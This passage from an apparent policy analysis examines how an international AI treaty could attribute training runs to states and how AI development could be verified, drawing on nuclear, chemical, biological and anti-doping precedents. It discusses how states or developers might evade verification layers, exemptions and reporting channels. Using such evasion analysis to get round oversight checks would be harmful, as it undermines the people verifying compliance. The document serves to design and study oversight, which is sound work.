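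The authority test made investigators gather more evidence, but the practical loss to the United States seems smaller than this objection implies. Chiang (2018), in *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime*, uses 45 US duty orders against China to show how the state directs enterprises and banks to supply materials and loans to favoured industries. He concludes that investigators can still find these enterprises and banks to be public bodies under the test. In a later dispute, the Appellate Body upheld the Commerce Department's approach to public bodies, according to FreightWaves' *WTO*. The US Trade Representative still attacked that ruling for weakening action against subsidies by Chinese state enterprises, as Third World Network reports, partly because the United States lost on other points.

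Chiang's argument rests partly on the "facts available" mechanism, which lets investigators base their decision on the information they have when a government or company withholds the rest. Withholding information is therefore risky in a subsidy investigation, whereas it did Serbia little harm at the ICJ. This difference could matter more to an AI treaty than the exact definition of a public body, since the state will usually hold the records that show who gave the orders.

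### An airport terminal in Yemen

A state enterprise that brings an investment claim has to show that it is not acting as the state. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, hears disputes between states and foreign investors but not between two states. Beijing Urban Construction Group, a wholly state-owned Chinese builder, agreed in 2006 to build an airport terminal in Sana'a for about $115 million. It later claimed that Yemen had used soldiers to force it off the site in July 2009. Yemen replied that ICSID could not hear the case because it was really a dispute between two states.

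Both sides accepted a test that Aron Broches, ICSID's first secretary-general, proposed in 1972. Under that test, a government-owned company can bring a claim unless it is acting as the government's agent or "discharging an essentially governmental function". In ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction* (2017), the tribunal called these conditions the mirror image of the ILC's Articles 5 and 8.

Yemen had plenty of evidence of state control. The builder's board represented the state's interests, two Beijing government bureaus supervised its assets, and party committees in such enterprises monitored how they carried out national policies. The tribunal found Yemen's account of the state-controlled economy "convincing but largely irrelevant". The builder had won an open tender on commercial merit, and Yemen itself said it had ended the contract because of poor work. The tribunal concluded that on this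 project the company was neither acting as China's agent nor performing a governmental function.

A company could therefore have internal party committees and be fully owned by the state, yet still be legally independent of it. The tribunal decided only whether this company could bring this claim, so it might have decided differently if the same builder had been working on another project, such as a military base.

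The tribunal also drew on an earlier case in which a Czech bank sued Slovakia. The bank had often promoted state policy, but the arbitrators allowed its claim because its activities were commercial in nature, whatever their purpose. Critics object that this test ignores the real reason for a state enterprise's work. The distinction between nature and purpose matters for AI because developers use much the same chips and computations to train a commercial chatbot and a model for an army. Private companies do this kind of training every day, so only its purpose makes the army's model look governmental.

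### Suing a state-owned developer abroad

Someone harmed by a foreign developer may prefer to sue it directly, and a state-owned developer may then claim sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not generally judge another state. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act is the sole basis for suing foreign states and their instrumentalities, as Stengel (2017) told a congressional commission. A company is normally an instrumentality if a foreign state directly owns most of its shares. It loses immunity for commercial activity that is connected closely enough to the United States, and courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature. A state-owned developer that sold Americans access to its model could therefore probably be sued over those sales. A claim about a training run in its home country would be harder to bring, because the claimant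 would usually have to show a direct effect in the United States.

Immunity helps decide where a victim can sue, but it does not settle whether a developer's act belongs to the state. JD Supra's *The World in U.S. Courts* (2017) covers a case in which a Delaware court found that the commercial-activity exception to immunity did not apply when Venezuela's state oil company moved assets home from its US subsidiary. In a related case a year later, the same court found that Venezuela controlled the company so extensively that creditors could pursue its assets for the state's debt. Private companies generally cannot claim this immunity, even when they work for governments. In 2021, a US appeals court refused it to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker that said it was acting for foreign states.

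### One training run, four developers

The differences between the tests are easier to see when they all apply to the same act. Suppose that four developers in one country each train a model above a limit their government has accepted. The government could stop any of them, but no official orders a run above the limit. The other facts are as follows:

- The ministry laboratory is part of the science ministry. Its director starts the run against the minister's orders.
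- The state company is 60% state-owned and is training a model to sell. The law tells it to carry out national AI policy, which it has done for years. Its state-appointed directors approve the annual budget without discussing the run.
- The private company has a state fund with 1% of its shares and no special rights. Its party committee knows about the run and does not object.
- The defence contractor is a private company building a model for the army. Officers help to plan and supervise the project, but the contract sets performance targets and leaves the size of the run to the company.

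The rows for the WTO and Broches tests show what would follow if an AI treaty borrowed those tests, since neither would formally govern a training run. In every row except the last, "yes" means the run counts as the state's act.

| Test | Ministry laboratory | State company | Private company with party committee | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: state organ | Yes | No | No | No |
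| Article 5: governmental authority | Not needed | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Article 8: instructions or effective control | Not needed | No | No | Probably not |
| Overall control | Not needed | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly |
| WTO: public body, or private body under direction | Yes | Probably | No | Possibly, as a private body |
| Broches: agent or governmental function | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
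| Can the developer claim immunity in a US court? | Yes, except for commercial activity | Yes, except for commercial activity | No | No |

The tests differ most in how they treat the state company. Its long record of carrying out national policy could make it a public body at the WTO, as a similar record did for China's banks, and that status would then cover its commercial work. Article 5 requires the training run itself to be an exercise of governmental authority, which is much harder to argue when the company intends to sell the product. The Broches test leads to the same answer as Article 5, because the ICSID tribunal treated a company's general duty to serve the state as too remote from the project in dispute.

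The officers' part in planning and supervising the defence contractor's work could amount to overall control, but it does not establish effective control of the decision to exceed the limit. The result under Article 8 might change if the company needed a run that large to meet the army's targets, because the breach would then be incidental to what the army had ordered. The result under the Broches test might change if arbitrators gave weight to the model's military purpose.

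The private company's run is not the state's act under any of the tests, even though the government could easily have stopped it, and the party committee's silence does not count as an instruction. The ministry laboratory's run is the state's act under every test, even though it is the only one of the four runs that the government had forbidden.

One documented order to exceed the limit would change the Article 8 result for all three companies, including the one in which the state holds only 1%. Raising that stake to 60% would not change the result.

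### How often attribution falls short of control

A state can direct many existing AI developers whose acts would not automatically count as its own under international law. Of these developers, only the public laboratories have a good chance of being state organs, depending on how closely each is tied to the government. To attribute a company's run to the state, other governments would normally need proof that officials had instructed or controlled that particular run.

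Humain and G42 are difficult cases because senior officials chair them. If Mohammed bin Salman approved an oversized training run as Humain's chairman, other governments could argue that Saudi Arabia had instructed the company to carry it out. Saudi Arabia could reply that he was acting for the company, and the outcome might depend on board papers that only Humain and the government could produce.

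The best-documented state powers over private laboratories are powers to block what they do, whereas Article 8 requires instruction or control. When China's planning agency prohibited the sale of Manus, the order was an act of the state, but it did not make China responsible for what Manus did next. Similarly, a government does not instruct or control a training run merely by failing to use its power to stop it. There is little public evidence of officials ordering particular runs, so the ILC rules would probably attribute very few private laboratories' runs to China or the United States.

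In law, then, the convergence argument's second premise holds for government laboratories but not for most companies, including many that could not defy a state order. States can agree on a broader rule, since special rules in a treaty override the ILC articles. Without such a rule, a treaty that forbade only the state itself to exceed the limit would cover a ministry's laboratory but not a state-owned company, unless someone could prove that the state had ordered the company to exceed it.

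## Inspecting developers with state ties

Other governments can hold a state responsible for a forbidden training run only if they learn that it happened. According to the third premise of the convergence argument, inspecting a state-controlled developer amounts to inspecting the state. Nuclear, chemical and biological inspectors have inspected both government and private sites for decades. Their experience suggests that state control can give inspectors access sooner but makes their findings harder to trust.

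### Consent, access, records and staff

Inspectors need permission to enter, access to the right rooms and machines, records to compare with what they see, and staff who can speak freely.

A state first consents to inspections by joining a treaty, and it often keeps a say over who the inspectors are. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which sets out the standard terms for states without nuclear weapons, requires the agency to get the state's consent to each inspector. If the state repeatedly rejects candidates, the agency's board considers how to respond.

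The owner of the site may have to agree as well. A ministry can order a state enterprise to admit inspectors, but the US Constitution protects private businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm whose owner had turned them away. Courts make exceptions for closely regulated trades such as firearms dealing, and Congress could try to bring AI training under the same exception.

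The US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention works in a similar way. For a routine inspection, officials ask the owner first and go to a judge for an administrative warrant if the owner refuses. If another country has demanded the inspection because it suspects cheating, an unwilling owner can insist on a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. A foreign government might struggle to supply that much evidence against an American AI laboratory. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states often hold back intelligence because disclosing it could expose the source.

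Owners have far less protection in China, where the internet regulator sent officials to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices soon after Anthropic's accusations. Officials there can enter a state-directed company almost as easily as a state-owned one.

Under the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits*, government personnel must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times, even at private American sites. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020) explains that the IAEA arranges any limits on access with the state and gives the state a chance to answer its questions. An inspector at a private plant may therefore get answers from the government more often than from the company.

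Records are easier to check when different parties hold them. A private developer's electricity supplier, cloud provider and auditors each keep their own records of its activity, so a false record from the developer would have to match theirs to escape notice. If the state owns the developer, the power company and the data centre, it may control all of these records. Under standard nuclear safeguards, the IAEA reduces this risk by taking its own measurements as well as using the state's accounts of its nuclear material.

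Employees of a state enterprise who contradict the official account contradict both their employer and their government. Engineers at a private laboratory can at least resign and join a competitor, but those with security clearances can go to prison for discussing classified work, and the travel limits on Chinese researchers also apply at private companies.

A state that gives inspectors access may also have something to hide from them. Iraq let IAEA inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites every year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War an extensive secret weapons programme that those visits had almost entirely missed. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more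 information and wider access.

Obstruction is not always evidence of a violation, though. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. The nuclear terms allow for this uncertainty. If the IAEA cannot verify that a state has kept its material out of weapons, its board can report this without proving that the state cheated.

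### Exemptions for military and security work

Even cooperative states keep some of their work outside the rules. The standard nuclear terms cover material in "all peaceful nuclear activities", whoever owns the site, so a state may withdraw material for a military use that does not involve explosives. VCDNP (2023), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, reports that the negotiators named naval propulsion as one such use. Paragraph 14 lays down the procedure:

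1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that the activity breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use, and that the material will not go into weapons while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the agency agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
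4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA neither approves the military activity nor receives classified information about it. The director general originally proposed requiring the board's approval for an exemption, but the final text requires only the agency's agreement and doesn't specify who gives it.

No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. A document that the IAEA circulated in 2025 includes the objection that the programme would transfer large amounts of weapon-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards, and could damage the credibility of the whole system. Negotiators of an AI treaty should expect similar disputes over any exemption they leave vague, even if nobody plans to use it at first.

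The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons objected to this exemption in the 1960s. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national-security significance. Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China later signed their own agreements. Under these voluntary offers, each state decides which sites are eligible. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so the two governments an AI regime needs most are used to choosing what inspectors may examine.

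The United States kept Johnson's exception when it accepted the Additional Protocol. According to a congressional finding in the U.S. Code, the United States will not allow inspections of locations and activities of direct national-security significance, or declare any information about them. This goes further than paragraph 14, because the IAEA does not learn how much the United States has left out. A side arrangement lists ways officials will protect security information during visits, but the State Department acknowledges in its letter in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* that the list is not complete.

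The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, exempts state aircraft, defined as those used in military, customs or police services. Because the exemption depends on how an aircraft is used, a state-owned airline's passenger jets are civil aircraft, and a private plane on a police operation may count as a state aircraft.

The EU AI Act also exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, regardless of the type of organisation involved. If a developer sells one system for both military and civilian use, the Act applies.

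The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence and lets governments exclude activities that protect national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. For other work, its rules apply most directly to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and each government chooses how to address the rest of the private sector. The convention would therefore apply more directly to a developer's work for a city's schools than to its work for private clients, and not at all to its work for the army.

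Since these exemptions depend mainly on what the work is for, a private laboratory with large defence contracts could be harder to inspect than a state enterprise that sells chatbots to the public. This is a problem for the convergence argument, which is based only on state control. Purpose is also harder to judge in AI than in aviation, because a developer may train a general model long before anyone decides whether a bank or an air force will use it.

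### Managed access at military sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place under another member's control, including any military site, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

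Under rules for *managed access*, the inspected state can limit what the inspectors see. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to testing whether a sample contains particular substances. It may also limit inspectors to a number of rooms that they pick at random. If it withholds full access to part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

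Nuclear and missile inspectors have used similar methods. The IAEA can examine especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises without taking them away. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into some of their most secret sites. Harack and colleagues explain that inspectors can weigh an object, measure its outside or examine it under a cover instead of looking at it directly.

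Managed access would need to work differently for AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has up to 108 hours after a challenge inspection team arrives in the country before it must let the team into the site. Chemical traces can last longer than that, but a data centre can finish one computing job and start another in minutes. Inspectors of AI developers would therefore depend much more on records kept continuously before the inspection.

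It is also unclear how well the challenge system would survive a serious dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The US law that carries out the convention lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exemption that the negotiators had left out of the convention.

### Biopreparat

Biopreparat was officially a civilian organisation that made medicines in the Soviet Union. It produced vaccines and antibiotics, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, with money from the defence ministry and a general in charge. The government created it in the early 1970s, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors.

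Western governments learned the scale of this work from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. After American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later wrote that the hosts kept the visitors out of some laboratories on quarantine grounds and gave implausible civilian explanations for chambers designed to test aerosols. At an institute in Siberia, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

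The senior officials spoke for both Biopreparat and the Soviet state, which fits the convergence argument. But the technicians worked for the same organisation, and the inspectors learned more from their brief admission than from the official answers. A state-controlled developer can therefore be a better source than the state, if inspectors can talk to the people who do the work.

Soviet experts made a return visit to four American sites in December 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, expected to find a weapons programme but concluded that there was none. He moved to the United States the following year and later described Biopreparat's work in a memoir under the name Ken Alibek.

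Russia admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that they could visit each other's non-military biological sites at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had agreed on rules.

American and British teams visited more Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited the United States and Britain. The Russian government could order Biopreparat's institutes to open, but the US government had promised access to plants it did not own and needed the companies' cooperation. The Russians visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had prepared for making biological weapons during the Second World War. Their suspicion of the plant was understandable, but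 it meant Pfizer had to answer for the army's history there.

The process stalled in the mid-1990s, mainly because the three governments could not agree on how to visit military sites. Russia's defence ministry kept its own biological laboratories closed, and Western leaders had other priorities in Moscow, such as the security of nuclear weapons. American drug companies also came to see inspections as a threat to their trade secrets. Harack and colleagues cite the risk to trade secrets as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system.

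An AI regime that began with commercial data centres and left military ones for later could stall before it reached the military ones. Companies would then have borne most of the burden of inspection, while governments would still know little about each other's most worrying work.

### Whom the AI proposals expect to cheat

Proposals for verifying AI agreements are mostly designed to work against a dishonest state. Harack and colleagues define the party under inspection as a state and assume it will break the rules if it can do so undetected. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow that party to be a company or a government, but look for methods that work even against a government determined to conceal violations. Scher and Thiergart imagine an opponent that might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

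An inspection method that works against a state should also work against a company with fewer resources. Baker and colleagues divide inspection into four checks: whether the developer produced its models as it claims, whether the models have the required properties, whether known data centres have any unexplained computing time, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheat would try to defeat the weakest check, so a regime is about as strong as that one.

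Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation independently. State control of the developer would probably affect some layers much more than others.

| Layer | How it works | Likely effect of state control |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Larger if the state also influences the chipmaker |
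| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Small, if both sides have vetted the devices |
| Physical sensors | Meters help to estimate total computing, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Small, if both sides have vetted the equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Large, because the state can punish them |
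| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Large, because the state can influence who speaks |
| National intelligence | Other governments gather information on their own | Moderate, because state secrecy protects the site |

The three hardware layers depend least on the honesty of the developer's staff, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues think a capable opponent could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start much sooner. An early regime would therefore rely heavily on people, and would be weakest at the developers where the state has the most power over staff.

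Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about interviews and whistleblowers than Scher and Thiergart are, because a state could keep inspectors away from anyone who had witnessed a violation, or give sensitive jobs only to people it trusted. Biopreparat offers some support for both views. Thousands of employees kept its secret for more than fifteen years, until one institute director left the country and revealed it.

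Physical inspections can partly make up for verification technology that isn't ready yet. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. A government can usually give inspectors access to its own laboratory faster than to a company's.

The visits may also reveal less than a government fears. Harack and colleagues expect that an inspector walking through a data centre would see the building's layout, the number of machines and how they connect, all of which the inspector is there to check. They advise states to keep the chips away from weapons and other secret equipment, because inspecting a shared site carries a greater risk of exposing secrets. Putting a public laboratory's computers on a military base makes them harder to inspect, even if the laboratory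 has nothing to hide.

Counting machines does not show what the machines are computing, and the number of AI chips in the world, already in the millions, is too large for frequent physical checks. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a form of managed access for data:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that fixes which data and code the chips used without revealing them.
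2. The inspecting side receives the string and keeps it.
3. The developer's government later supplies the actual data to a neutral data centre that both sides have examined and continue to monitor.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the string, then run tests that both sides have approved.
5. The inspecting side learns whether the data passed, but does not see the data.

If the tests gave an unclear result, a human assessor could study the material inside the neutral data centre and send out a single yes-or-no judgment. Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped afterwards like a computer's, Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years. They also consider having assessors live at an isolated site, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

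They judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after about five years of serious work. They are much less hopeful about verifying compliance with rules on AI in weapons.

Harack and colleagues also distinguish direct verification, in which foreign or international inspectors examine the activity themselves, from indirect verification, in which they rely on a national regulator. The inspected state will tend to prefer indirect verification because it protects secrets, while other states will prefer direct verification because it gives them better information. Harack and colleagues do not favor either approach, but Blix's warning about owners who inspect their own elevators strengthens the case for direct verification of state-owned developers.

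### When a tenth of the chips are exempt

Harack and colleagues conclude that if inspectors could perfectly check 80% of a state's AI chips, the concern about the remaining 20% would depend on the purpose of the agreement.

Take a site with 100,000 chips, a tenth of which are exempt because they do military work. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a well-run training job gets from an Nvidia H100, the exempt chips together perform:

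10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

They would reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield proposes extra scrutiny, in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. Inspectors could account for every operation on the other 90,000 chips and still know nothing about this run. Smaller and larger exemptions change the time in proportion:

| Exempt share of the site | Exempt chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
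|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | about 2,900 days |
| 5% | 5,000 | about 580 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | about 290 days |
| 20% | 20,000 | about 145 days |

These times assume that the exempt chips work on one model without a break. Armed forces that divided them among many tasks would need longer, and under a treaty limit of 10²⁷ operations every time would be ten times as long. Faster chips would shorten the times. The results are the same whether the exempt chips belong to a ministry or to a private company with a defence contract.

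The percentage of chips exempted matters less than their number and speed. If a country with a million chips exempted a tenth of them, those 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A treaty could instead cap the total amount of exempt computing. At the same speed, a cap of 10²⁶ operations a year would allow at most about 7,900 exempt chips.

Inspectors could enforce such a cap only if they knew how many chips were exempt. They would learn this from the state under a rule like paragraph 14, which requires a state to report the quantity of exempt material but not to describe its use. Under a rule like the US national-security exclusion, inspectors would have to estimate the number from chip sales, satellite images and intelligence.

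Harack and colleagues suggest a way to include some military computing without revealing where it takes place. Both sides would inspect a set of chips in a shipping container and fit it with monitoring equipment. The armed forces could then move the container to a secret location, and it would keep sending evidence that the chips were being used within the rules. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, partly because the monitoring data might reveal the container's position.

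Paragraph 14 also works better for uranium than it would for AI. When uranium returns from a submarine to peaceful use, inspectors can measure it and apply safeguards again. If a military laboratory releases an exempt model for civilian use, inspectors can test that copy, but they cannot easily tell how many others exist, and the chips used to train it may already be in use for something else. A treaty with a military exemption would therefore need rules for the model as well as the chips. The EU AI Act already applies to a military system once someone puts it to civilian use.

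## Reporting by developers with state ties

Inspectors would visit most AI developers only occasionally. Between visits, an international agency would have to rely on reports of planned training runs, safety tests and accidents. If the third premise of the convergence argument is right, a report from a state-controlled developer is as good as one from its government, and the agency could accept either. Whether it should depends mainly on who can change a report before the agency receives it.

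### Relay, direct and parallel reports

On the *relay route*, the developer reports to its government, which then reports to the agency. On the *direct route*, the developer reports directly to the agency. On the *parallel route*, the developer and the government each send the agency their own report.

Nuclear safeguards in most countries, including Canada, use the relay route. The state reports changes in its nuclear material to the IAEA every month, and the standard terms allow it 30 days after the month ends to do so. The agency may therefore not learn of a change made on 1 May until the end of June. In that time, 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

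Nuclear operators in the European Union, including France's state-owned EDF, report directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors. Under the Euratom treaty, they must also tell their governments what they have reported. When nuclear material moves between countries, the IAEA can compare the sending state's report with the receiving state's, which is a version of the parallel route in which both reporters are states.

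| Route | What the developer can do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Mislead the government or tell it late | Alter, delay or withhold the report without the developer's help |
| Direct | Alter, delay or withhold the report | Interfere only by instructing the developer or forbidding it to report |
| Parallel | Alter, delay or withhold its own report | Alter, delay or withhold its own report, and the developer's too if it can instruct the developer |

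Either the developer or the state can block a relayed report, but a national regulator can also correct the developer's mistakes and remove trade secrets. A government that has signed a report can't later claim that it knew nothing about the training run. If the developer reports directly to the agency, the government might first hear of a forbidden run from the agency, and could then truthfully reply that the company had acted alone.

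If a government can dictate what a developer writes, the developer's reports will give the government's version whichever of the three routes they take. The Saudi government can probably do this at Humain, whose chairman is the Saudi crown prince. Anthropic could send a report that US officials disliked, though it would have to consider how they might react.

### What a second report is worth

A second report is useful because its writer may reveal what the first writer concealed. Suppose the agency starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that a developer has broken a limit. Each reporter calls a real breach clean 30% of the time, and neither ever reports a breach that did not happen. If every report is clean, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of a breach:

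P(breach | all reports clean) = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

Here *q* is the chance that all the reports would be clean if there had been a breach. With one clean report, *q* is 0.3, and the chance of a breach falls from 10% to 3.2%. With two independent clean reports, *q* is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance of a breach falls to 1.0%. If the state writes both reports, the second is clean whenever the first is, so *q* stays at 0.3 and the chance of a breach stays at 3.2%.

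Many developers would fall between independence and complete control. If the second reporter copies the first in a fraction *c* of cases and makes its own judgment in the rest, then *q* = 0.3 × (c + 0.3 × (1 − c)).

| How often the second reporter copies the first | Chance that both call a real breach clean | Chance of a breach after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 1.0% |
| 25% of the time | 14% | 1.6% |
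| 50% of the time | 20% | 2.1% |
| 75% of the time | 25% | 2.7% |
| Always | 30% | 3.2% |

Two independent reporters would expose 91% of breaches, compared with 70% if the state wrote both reports. The 70% figure is too high for a state that has decided to cheat. If the state conceals every breach, *q* is 1, and the chance of a breach stays at 10% however many clean reports it sends.

Reports can also lack independence even when no one has given orders. If a regulator copies its figures from the developer's logs, any gap in the logs will appear in both reports. The agency might therefore learn more from a rough estimate based on the site's electricity use than from a detailed report that repeats the developer's numbers.

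If the convergence argument is correct, parallel reports are harder to justify, because the more completely a state controls its developer, the less the developer's report adds to the state's.

### Laws that close the direct route

Domestic law may prevent a developer from reporting independently, even if it wants to. Chinese laws restrict what companies may tell foreigners, separately from any duty to share information with their government under the National Intelligence Law.

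Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the consequences are serious, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence. An international AI agency might not count as a foreign law-enforcement body, but a cautious company would probably ask for permission anyway. The same article requires officials to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, so an AI treaty could provide for approval in advance.

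Rules on software flaws, which took effect on the same day, require a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. People who discover flaws may not share unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's AI agent found an unknown flaw in widely used American software, the developer could warn the American company but not an international agency.

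In 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a severe software flaw. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that runs on servers around the world, and had privately reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool.

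US law restricts direct reports mainly according to their subject. Under the Espionage Act, giving national-defence information to someone not entitled to receive it can lead to ten years in prison. A laboratory with classified contracts would therefore need the government's permission to describe its classified work to an international agency, so in practice reports on that work would take the relay route.

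Export controls cover some unclassified information too. If an American company gives controlled technical information to a foreign national, even inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Sharing one report with an agency whose staff come from fifty countries could therefore require many licences. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended these controls to the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the most advanced closed models. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

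Under these controls, an American laboratory can still report a good deal, such as the date of a training run and roughly how much computing it used. Existing export rules also exempt items that companies send to the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate for official inspection work. A similar exemption could cover an AI agency, but it would not declassify any information.

### What staff may tell a foreign body

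A whistleblower inside a state-controlled developer can supply an independent report. American employees may generally talk to an international body about matters that are not classified, export-controlled or confidential to their employer, but much of what the body would want to know falls into one of those categories.

US whistleblower laws protect employees who report to particular people, nearly all of them American officials. Staff of defence contractors can go to Congress, an inspector general or the officials who manage the contract. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report serious risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable managers. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who report a suspected crime by disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official. An engineer who took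 the same information to an international agency could lose her job and face a lawsuit.

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally gives state secrets or "intelligence" to an organisation abroad, with sentences of up to life imprisonment in especially serious cases. The Supreme People's Court has defined intelligence to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests, even if nobody has classified them. An engineer at DeepSeek could not safely assume that the details of an unusually large training run fell outside that definition.

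The EU's whistleblower directive is a useful model for an AI treaty because it protects people who report to EU bodies as well as to national authorities. A treaty could require every member to give the same protection to people who report to the treaty's agency. This protection would help most in countries where courts are willing to enforce it against the government.

### The Moscow laboratory

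Russia's anti-doping laboratory in Moscow belonged to the state and answered to the sports ministry, but it entered its test results directly into a database run by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which accredited the laboratory. The system depended on the laboratory to report Russian athletes who failed their tests.

In May 2016 the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, who had fled to the United States, told the New York Times how it had hidden doping. WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. His first report, in July 2016, described a procedure that he called the "disappearing positive methodology":

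1. An initial test found a banned substance in an athlete's sample.
2. Before confirming the result, the laboratory told the deputy sports minister, and officials worked out which athlete had given the sample.
3. The deputy minister replied "quarantine" or "save".
4. If he replied "quarantine", the laboratory continued its analysis as usual. If he replied "save", it reported the sample to WADA as clean and falsified its own records to match.

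McLaren had data on 577 positive initial tests, and the ministry had chosen to save 312 of them (54%). If the earlier calculation used 54% instead of 30%, one clean report would reduce the chance of a breach only from 10% to 5.7%.

The ministry needed another method for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi because foreign experts were working in the laboratory there. At night, staff passed sample bottles through a hole in the wall to a room that the security service controlled. Its officers had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the urine inside was replaced with clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier. McLaren concluded that the sports ministry had directed and overseen the cheating with the security service's help. In his second report, in December 2016, he found that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in or benefited from the scheme.

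WADA later wanted the laboratory's raw data to pursue individual athletes. In September 2018 it lifted its suspension of Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that Russia hand over the data, and a WADA team copied it in Moscow in January 2019. WADA already had a copy that a whistleblower had supplied in 2017. When its investigators compared the two, they found that someone had removed hundreds of suspicious results from the official copy and altered or deleted the files behind them. Some of the changes dated from the weeks before the team's visit. Someone had also planted fake messages suggesting that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes.

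The official copy alone would have misled WADA about many athletes. The whistleblower's copy exposed the changes because it had left Russian control before anyone made them. A second official copy from the same server would have contained the same deletions.

WADA imposed four years of sanctions on Russia in December 2019. A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport reduced them to two years, ending on 16 December 2022. During that time, Russia could not use its name, flag or anthem at the Olympics or world championships, although athletes who were not suspended could compete as neutrals. The formal defendant was RUSADA, which did not control the laboratory, and the penalty fell largely on athletes and officials. Signing, being inspected and answering for a breach had been split among different parties, even though the ministry had been deciding which results to report.

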